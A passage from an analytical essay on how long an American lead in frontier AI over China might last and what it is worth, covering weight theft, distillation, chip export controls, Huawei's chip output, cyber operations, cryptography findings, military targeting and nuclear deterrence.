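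Stealing the weights would be far worse for the leader, because the thief gets a working copy at once. A model of K3's size, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up 1.4 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying takes 13 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The thief could remove the safeguards, train the model further, and distill from it without limit. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and the weights alone wouldn't show how to build the next one.

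RAND, an American research organization, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

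RAND's level 4 assumes an attacker with about 100 people and $10 million, while level 5 assumes about 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but did not promise to stop state programs that specifically targeted it. Its defenses may well be better now. But if Beijing believed a model would mean "game over", stealing it would be the kind of top-priority operation that level 5 describes.

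No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but smaller leaks show that weights can get out easily. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy on a public forum about a week later.

### What withholding a model does

Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview but didn't receive its weights, so they couldn't leak them, as happened with Llama. Restricting access to selected partners also removed the public interface that distillers rely on. By September, Anthropic had detected no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It may have missed some, but a distillation campaign involving millions of exchanges would be hard to hide among a small number of vetted customers.

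Withholding a model does not stop hiring, theft or independent discovery, and it works poorly against distillation if competitors release something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and the US agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from it by mid-2026. Fable 5, which roughly equals Mythos Preview in general ability, became publicly available in June. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied distillers a teacher model of comparable general ability for about two months at most.

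Rivals may need more time to catch up in hacking, because Fable 5's public version keeps its cyber safeguards on, and these were enough to drive Z.ai away. A company can therefore release a model's common skills and withhold its rare ones, as long as its own safeguards and other companies' hold.

### Which jumps would spread

A capability jump that comes from a new training method will probably spread within months, as the jump from OpenAI's o1 did. OpenAI hid the details of its method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, but kept it exclusive for only about four months. The method was easy to describe, worked on problems with checkable answers, and built on algorithms that DeepSeek already had. A developer could keep a method exclusive for longer if rivals had no clue how it worked or couldn't produce the training data it needed.

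When a capability jump comes from scale, rivals may know exactly how to match it but lack the chips to do so. Scale probably produced the gains in both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which would explain why OpenAI could match most of Anthropic's advance in 16 days while Chinese developers, with the same public information, have needed more than eight months to match its exploit development.

Distillation can shorten that wait for skills that many customers use every day, such as programming. It helps less with long, unusual tasks that developers keep behind safeguards. The American lead in those tasks could last until Chinese companies can afford a similar training run, unless someone steals the weights first.

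## Computing power and chip export controls

Chips are the slowest part of the American lead to copy. Training methods can be described in a paper and model weights can be copied onto a disk, but making a leading AI chip requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from South Korean and American companies. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

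Developers need compute to train a model, to run the experiments that show what is worth training, and to run the finished model for its users. Two countries with equally good models can therefore have unequal capacity if one has more chips to run its model on. If each AI agent uses one chip, a country with a million spare chips can run a million agents, and a country with 100,000 can run a tenth as many. The two models would score the same on tests, but the second country would need ten times as long to search the same software for flaws.

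Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times the compute, not being a few months ahead in research. At that ratio, even if China pooled all its chips while American companies competed with one another, a single company with about 11 percent of US compute could match China's total.

### Who has the chips

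Bessent's figure of 50 percent for 2025 looks too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of the chips by number, but they are weaker.

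Most of the rise that Bessent forecast for 2028 seems to have happened already. His forecast of 80 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China implies a ratio of about five to one, which would be better for China than the seven to one implied by Epoch's figures. He may have been counting all computing, not only AI chips.

Epoch's shares count chips by location, so they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Chinese companies will rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Epoch's estimates imply that roughly 2 million were located in China at the end of 2025.

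The gap is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's biggest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, used the heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and combined that with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

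According to Epoch AI, the world record for a single site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is about 27 months behind the record.

### A tenfold gap in months

The formula for the follower's wait, log R / log g, also works for chips. Here is a tenfold gap (R = 10) at two recent growth rates (g):

| Measure | Yearly growth | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute in the world, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 23 months |
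| Compute sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 30 months |

The growth rates come from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

Either figure is several times the lag that evaluators measured between the two countries' best models this summer, which was about five months. One reason is that algorithms are improving too. If better algorithms triple what a given set of chips can do each year in both countries, effective compute grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3). A tenfold shortage of chips then puts a country 12 months behind.

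National totals are also a poor guide to what a single lab can use, because most AI compute doesn't go to frontier labs, according to Epoch AI. If the best Chinese lab trains with a third of the compute of its best American rival, the same calculation gives a lag of just under six months. That is close to the measured lag, but the match may be partly luck, because distillation also shortens the lag.

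Measuring the lead in months leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. When the follower trains an equal model, it still has only a tenth as many chips to run it on. The calculation also assumes that both countries add chips at the same rate. If American compute grew 3.3 times a year and Chinese compute 2.5 times, a tenfold gap would grow to about seventeenfold after two years.

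### Huawei against Nvidia

China's rate depends heavily on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI gives these estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (quadrillion 4-bit operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
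| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's total output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Per dollar, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's but has the same memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes its answers, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive at running models than at training them.

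Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than last year's 910C, with about 0.5 H100-equivalents of computing power compared with 0.76. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Huawei probably shrank each processor from about 665 square millimeters to 400 to limit the losses from defects. If SMIC's wafers average one defect per five square centimeters, about 26 percent of the larger processors would have none, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones.

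Memory is the tightest limit on production. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest use slower memory, or foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia makes now. Chinese demand already exceeds Huawei's supply, and the company has put off selling its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

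China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, Yew and Wen (2026) say this could help China narrow the gap. Because electricity is plentiful, Huawei can connect many inefficient chips. Its 384-chip system draws nearly four times the power of a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware.

But electricity can't replace memory chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger draws 170 megawatts. At that efficiency, all the AI chips Huawei makes this year would need less than two gigawatts, and China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if it obtained the chips some other way, or if American companies ran short of power for theirs.

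### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022. The main changes since then are:

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, and on tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
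| October 2023 | Limits on fast chips regardless of their connections | Nvidia designed the H20, slow at arithmetic but with fast memory |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
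| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Official Nvidia sales to China paused, then Washington allowed them again that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200, a much stronger chip | Nvidia prepared to sell H200s to China |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and on sales to five more countries | Too early to tell |

The early rules allowed Nvidia to design chips just under each limit. The tool restrictions have probably done more lasting damage, since SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

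The H200 licenses could instead increase China's computing power. An H200 does about twice as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a hypothetical sale of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters have to show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers.

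Smuggling has weakened the controls too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Some of the evidence comes from customs records. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

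Renting was generally legal until a new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s. That threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. Bessent was directly involved, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

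The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export bureau, and that Bessent was among those pressing the department to act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. The same day, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with the controls,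 and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters argue that a rival can copy a model in months but can't copy the chip factories, so the controls put a lasting limit on the scale of a rival whose models lag only briefly. Anthropic and many China hawks add that the limit matters most just before AI takes over AI research. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other critics answer that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

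DeepSeek's experience partly supports both sides of the debate over export controls. The company trained its efficient V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800 chips, using software designed around the slow connections between them. The shortage of chips probably encouraged that work. But American labs can use DeepSeek's published methods on many more chips, so this kind of efficiency improves what both countries can do without closing the gap between them.

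DeepSeek then tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models, not train them. The order would take half of this year's estimated production of the chip and add roughly as much computing capacity as Horinger. Huang has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

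Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Huawei's software will also improve as more labs use it.

Rhodium Group estimated how many times as much compute the United States will have as Chinese companies in 2030, counting what they rent:

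| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

The critics' argument depends on export policy changing how fast Chinese chip production grows. If selling chips keeps that growth slow and withholding them makes it fast, both policies end with a fivefold American lead. Strict controls would still give the United States a wider lead in the meantime, at 12 times in 2027 compared with 7. If Chinese production grows at the same speed either way, strict controls are clearly better for the American lead.

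The evidence favors supporters of the controls until about 2028. Beijing was subsidizing chipmaking years before the controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying H20 chips that Washington had allowed. More demand for Huawei's chips also can't quickly produce the memory or lithography machines that China lacks. The forecasts for 2030 are much less certain, and the critics could be right about the decade after that.

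China can also make the controls hard for Washington to maintain by withholding critical materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from there. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in chip supply, so a complete break would probably hurt China more. But China can put pressure on Washington without a complete break. When Nvidia's sales resumed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to allow them to get China's shipments of critical materials moving again, according to SemiAnalysis. Rhodium expects fear of such retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to either policy.

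## What a lead of months is worth in cyber operations and war

A lead in AI models gives the United States power over China only if it puts the models to use, which takes up part of the lead. The government first has to get access to a model, and its agencies or armed forces then have to build it into their work and learn when to trust it. The weakness they want to exploit has to still exist by then, and American leaders have to be willing to act before China catches up.

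By the earlier estimate, China at its ordinary pace would need about thirteen months to match Mythos Preview's exploit development. If the US government took three months to get the model and six to put it to work, it would have four months to use it before China caught up. A six-month lead would end before the government had put the model to work.

The delay is longest for an agency's first system. Once that system works, the agency can swap in a newer model much faster. A country that stays a few months ahead year after year therefore gets more from its lead than a country that makes a single jump.

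### Defenders first

Anthropic used its head start for defense. Its Project Glasswing gave companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos Preview, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought restricting the model's release was necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic warned in its announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic Claude Mythos trial closed to the public*, that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

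Bessent's first response to Mythos was also defensive. Days before his "step function" remarks, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of the largest banks about the model. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could endanger the payment systems banks use to send each other money. One such system, the Fed's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. If an attacker stopped it for a day, nearly 900,000 transfers averaging more than $5 million each would need another route, and the private alternatives lack the capacity to handle them.

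Bessent then helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new cyber clearinghouse. Mythos had given the United States a lead over China but had also shown how much the American economy depends on software that a similar model could attack.

The value of a head start depends on how fast owners repair their systems. The table shows what share would still be exposed when an attacker gets equal ability. The repair speeds are assumptions, chosen to show the range:

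| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 8 months | Exposed after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (browsers that update themselves) | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 6 months (company servers) | 40% | 22% |
| 3 years (hospital and factory equipment) | 86% | 78% |

Five extra months help company servers the most. With or without the extra time, browsers are nearly safe and most of the old equipment is still exposed.

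Later warnings suggest defenders had little time. In June, agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, said of AI-powered attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products and gain from alarm, but the intelligence agencies have less reason to exaggerate. Days after the letter, OpenAI restricted its Astra model's strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

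### Why secret flaws lose their value

The United States could also use a better model to look for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and exploit them for spying or sabotage.

Using a zero-day risks exposing it. An attack leaves traces, and if the victim's security team works out what happened, the software's maker can fix the flaw and other hackers can copy the method. Disclosing the flaw leads to the same result faster. Attackers can also study what the fix changed and use what they learn to attack machines that haven't been updated.

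A secret flaw loses value too, because someone else may find it. Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws, and each has a 5 percent chance per month of being found and fixed. After six months, about 74 remain. If defenders get an equally good model and the chance rises to 20 percent, about 26 remain.

Fixing a flaw in shared software, such as a popular browser, also protects users in both China and the United States. For each flaw, the US government therefore has to choose between making everyone safer and keeping a way into Chinese systems. Project Glasswing opted to have thousands of such flaws fixed.

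An intruder who has already used a flaw to enter a network may be able to stay inside after the owner fixes the flaw. That access can outlast the lead, but only until someone notices the intruder.

In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers. Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined this question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). Attackers now need only one flaw among millions of lines of code. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the RAND team thinks AI could weaken that advantage by writing code with far fewer flaws. But the AI tools that guard a network would also become targets, and replacing old code takes much longer than a few months.

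### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The clearest current case of an exclusive finding involves mathematics rather than faulty software. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

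Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a US briefing that the December findings do concern algorithms in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

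A software maker can patch an ordinary bug, but when the weakness is in the mathematics, every affected product needs a different algorithm. The US standards body NIST has already approved replacements that the new weaknesses don't affect. These are post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to them several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

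If such a weakness affects how two computers agree on a secret key, an intelligence agency able to exploit it could decrypt messages it recorded years ago, and switching to a new algorithm would not protect those messages. If the weakness affects only digital signatures, the agency could forge them only until the target switched algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which case applies. The companies also said the findings are no immediate threat to the public, which suggests that a practical attack is still difficult or expensive.

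Two companies made the finding independently, so it was not exclusive for long, even inside the United States. They point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Chinese researchers also know from the public warning that there is something to find, much as DeepSeek knew from the release of o1 that reasoning models worked.

Washington had good reason to give the warning anyway, because American banks and agencies rely on the same cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the difficulty of alerting the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Mixed messages that week had alarmed investors, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. In July, however, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued that this was a perfect time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already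 changing its algorithms.

No public evidence shows whether American intelligence agencies used the weaknesses before the announcement. If they did, the United States will keep whatever they learned, but the method will lose value as targets switch, and China can switch too.

### The best models belong to companies

In the cryptography case, the companies went to the government on their own initiative. But companies and the government can also clash, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

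Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the US supply chain, using a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Bloomberg reported that in March the company won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology. Anthropic was still in court with the Pentagon in April, when Bessent praised Mythos as a national breakthrough.

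In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). By mid-November the ruling still stood, and the litigation had lasted longer than the three to six months that Bessent gave for the American lead.

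Competition reduces the problem, because the Pentagon can switch suppliers if OpenAI can match most of Anthropic's advance in 16 days. But the Pentagon would still have to agree on terms and adapt its systems, and the new supplier might ask for similar limits.

Other parts of the government can also interfere. In June, Mythos and Fable were offline after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on national security grounds. On June 26, Mueller reported that Anthropic was still negotiating with the administration to bring them back.

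### Maven in the Iran war

The US military has put AI into combat faster than this dispute might suggest. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Maven has since grown into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets, and the software company Palantir now builds it. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

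One of the strikes in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, call the conflict America's first full-scale AI war and stress how much of it remains hidden, so any lesson drawn from Minab is provisional.

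Speed makes bad intelligence more dangerous. If 1 percent of the entries in a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every two days, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten a day. The faster force will also have less time to check each target. A better model might detect conflicting reports about a building, but it can't correct an old record if nobody has collected newer information.

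Maven is also weak evidence that a lead of months decides wars. The Pentagon had spent almost nine years building it, and the war with Iran began before Anthropic announced Mythos. The US advantage came from that preparation and from aircraft, munitions and intelligence that Iran could not match.

China could match much more of it. In a long battle of attrition, numbers can also make up for quality. The RAND team uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, in which a force's strength is

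effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Suppose one side has 300 aircraft, each nine times as effective as the enemy's, and the enemy has 950. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The larger one has 950², or 902,500, and wins. Germany's first jet fighter had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, and RAND's analysts doubt that either side could do better against a capable rival today. The law leaves out geography, supply and surprise, but it shows why better software can't easily make up for a shortage of aircraft, which would take longer to fix than the lead lasts.

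### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

American power over China is limited as long as China can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, an ability known as second-strike capability. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this capability with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over China, the United States would need a way to neutralize China's second-strike capability.

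In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could let a country attack a nuclear-armed rival without facing nuclear retaliation. The attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They think AI could help with all three but is unlikely to make any of them reliable.

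Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes. The defender can use decoys or jam the sensors. Missing one submarine could be disastrous, since some can carry up to 200 warheads.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is even more doubtful, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually.

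Mobile missiles are a better target for AI. China and Russia carry some of theirs on large trucks, which move between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and a model could search them for the trucks. But cheap measures such as netting over roads and dummy launchers help the defender here too. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, concludes that such countermeasures make space-based radar unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

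An attacker has to destroy every target at once. With an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it has about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent, the chance is only about 61 percent. In practice the chances are linked, because a method that finds one launcher will probably find others like it. That improves the attacker's odds of complete success, but one good decoy could also defeat the whole plan.

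Communications are harder to assess because outsiders know little about their weaknesses. A cyberattack on them could delay a response, which might give the attacker time to find more launchers. But the attacker can't rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war. Some countries have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation.

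RAND's analysts argue that AI can improve hiding as much as finding. A "fog of war machine" would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. They also say that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But computers often find good solutions to NP-hard problems in practice, and missing information is a more serious obstacle to finding forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the argument about hiding, which it credits to Edward Geist, with the fear of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming strike.

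### China's forces are weaker than Russia's

The general case for deterrence fits Russia better than China. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, modeled an American nuclear strike on Chinese missiles. The silos are already visible to satellites, and even if China filled its new silo fields, no more than two or three of those missiles would survive. China has six missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, but they are far noisier than American or Russian ones. Even with its mobile force on high alert, China in the 2030s might be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads after such a strike.

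Those warheads could still devastate American cities. Each has a yield of 425 kilotons, about 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States would also have to keep much of its arsenal in reserve against Russia. Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran suggests how hard mobile missiles are to eliminate. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had already smuggled drones into the country, and it claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force.

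Nuclear strategists disagree about whether 30 surviving warheads would deter an American president. Many academics hold that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. US policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that found a few more launchers would be worth having, even if it never found them all.

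### The cost and time of a disarming strike

The best case that AI could upset this balance rests on cheaper military hardware. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making such hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive. The other side could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to stop it.

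Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cut in costs look optimistic. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, a two- to threefold cut. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by about 70 to 80 percent, without the help of better robots. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it only to $1 million, the same as the missile it has to hit, and decoys cost much less than missiles.

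Construction takes years in any case. The first American satellite in a planned radar network is due in 2028. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take about a decade. Slow construction also endangers the defender, who might need a new submarine or warhead before it could be ready. But the defender can deploy netting and decoys much faster, and can see satellites being launched.

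Software that searches existing intelligence is the exception. It needs no visible construction, so China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. Winter-Levy considers this one of the more likely ways for a dangerous window to open, especially if AI improves too fast for governments to respond. Even then, the president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on a system that nobody had been able to test. The United States did not use its early atomic monopoly to launch a disarming strike, when it had much less retaliation to fear.

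A small improvement could do harm even if it did not make such a strike possible. RAND warned in a report covered by Government Executive (2018) that even modest gains in tracking missiles could undermine a country's sense of security. China might then build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner, leaving the United States in more danger than before it had the lead.

### What the United States could keep

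The advantages differ in how much of their value would remain once China had an equally good model:

| Advantage | Could a lead of months deliver it? | Value after China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired American software | Yes, where owners update quickly | Lasts, but most repairs protect China too |
| Stolen documents and decrypted messages | Yes | Lasts, though the information ages |
| Hidden access to Chinese networks | Yes | Lasts until someone finds it |
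| Secret software flaws | Yes | Falls quickly |
| Faster targeting | Only with a system already in service | Shrinks as China builds its own |
| Ability to disarm China | Very unlikely | Falls as China adds decoys and warheads |

The lasting gains are mostly in defense and intelligence. They are worth having but far too small to let Washington dictate terms to Beijing.

A temporary edge could also bring lasting gains in a war, because the other side would not recover its sunken ships when its models improved. But an American president who wanted to use the edge this way against China would have to start or escalate a war with a nuclear power over an advantage that might last less than a year.

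## Whether invention or widespread use decides national power

A technology can also increase a country's power slowly and without war, by making its economy more productive than its rivals'. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technological revolutions have mostly changed the ranking of nations in this way. The winner was the country that used the new technology most widely, which was sometimes not the country that had led in inventing it. If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead with a model like Mythos matters much less than what American companies do with such models over the next few decades.

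### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

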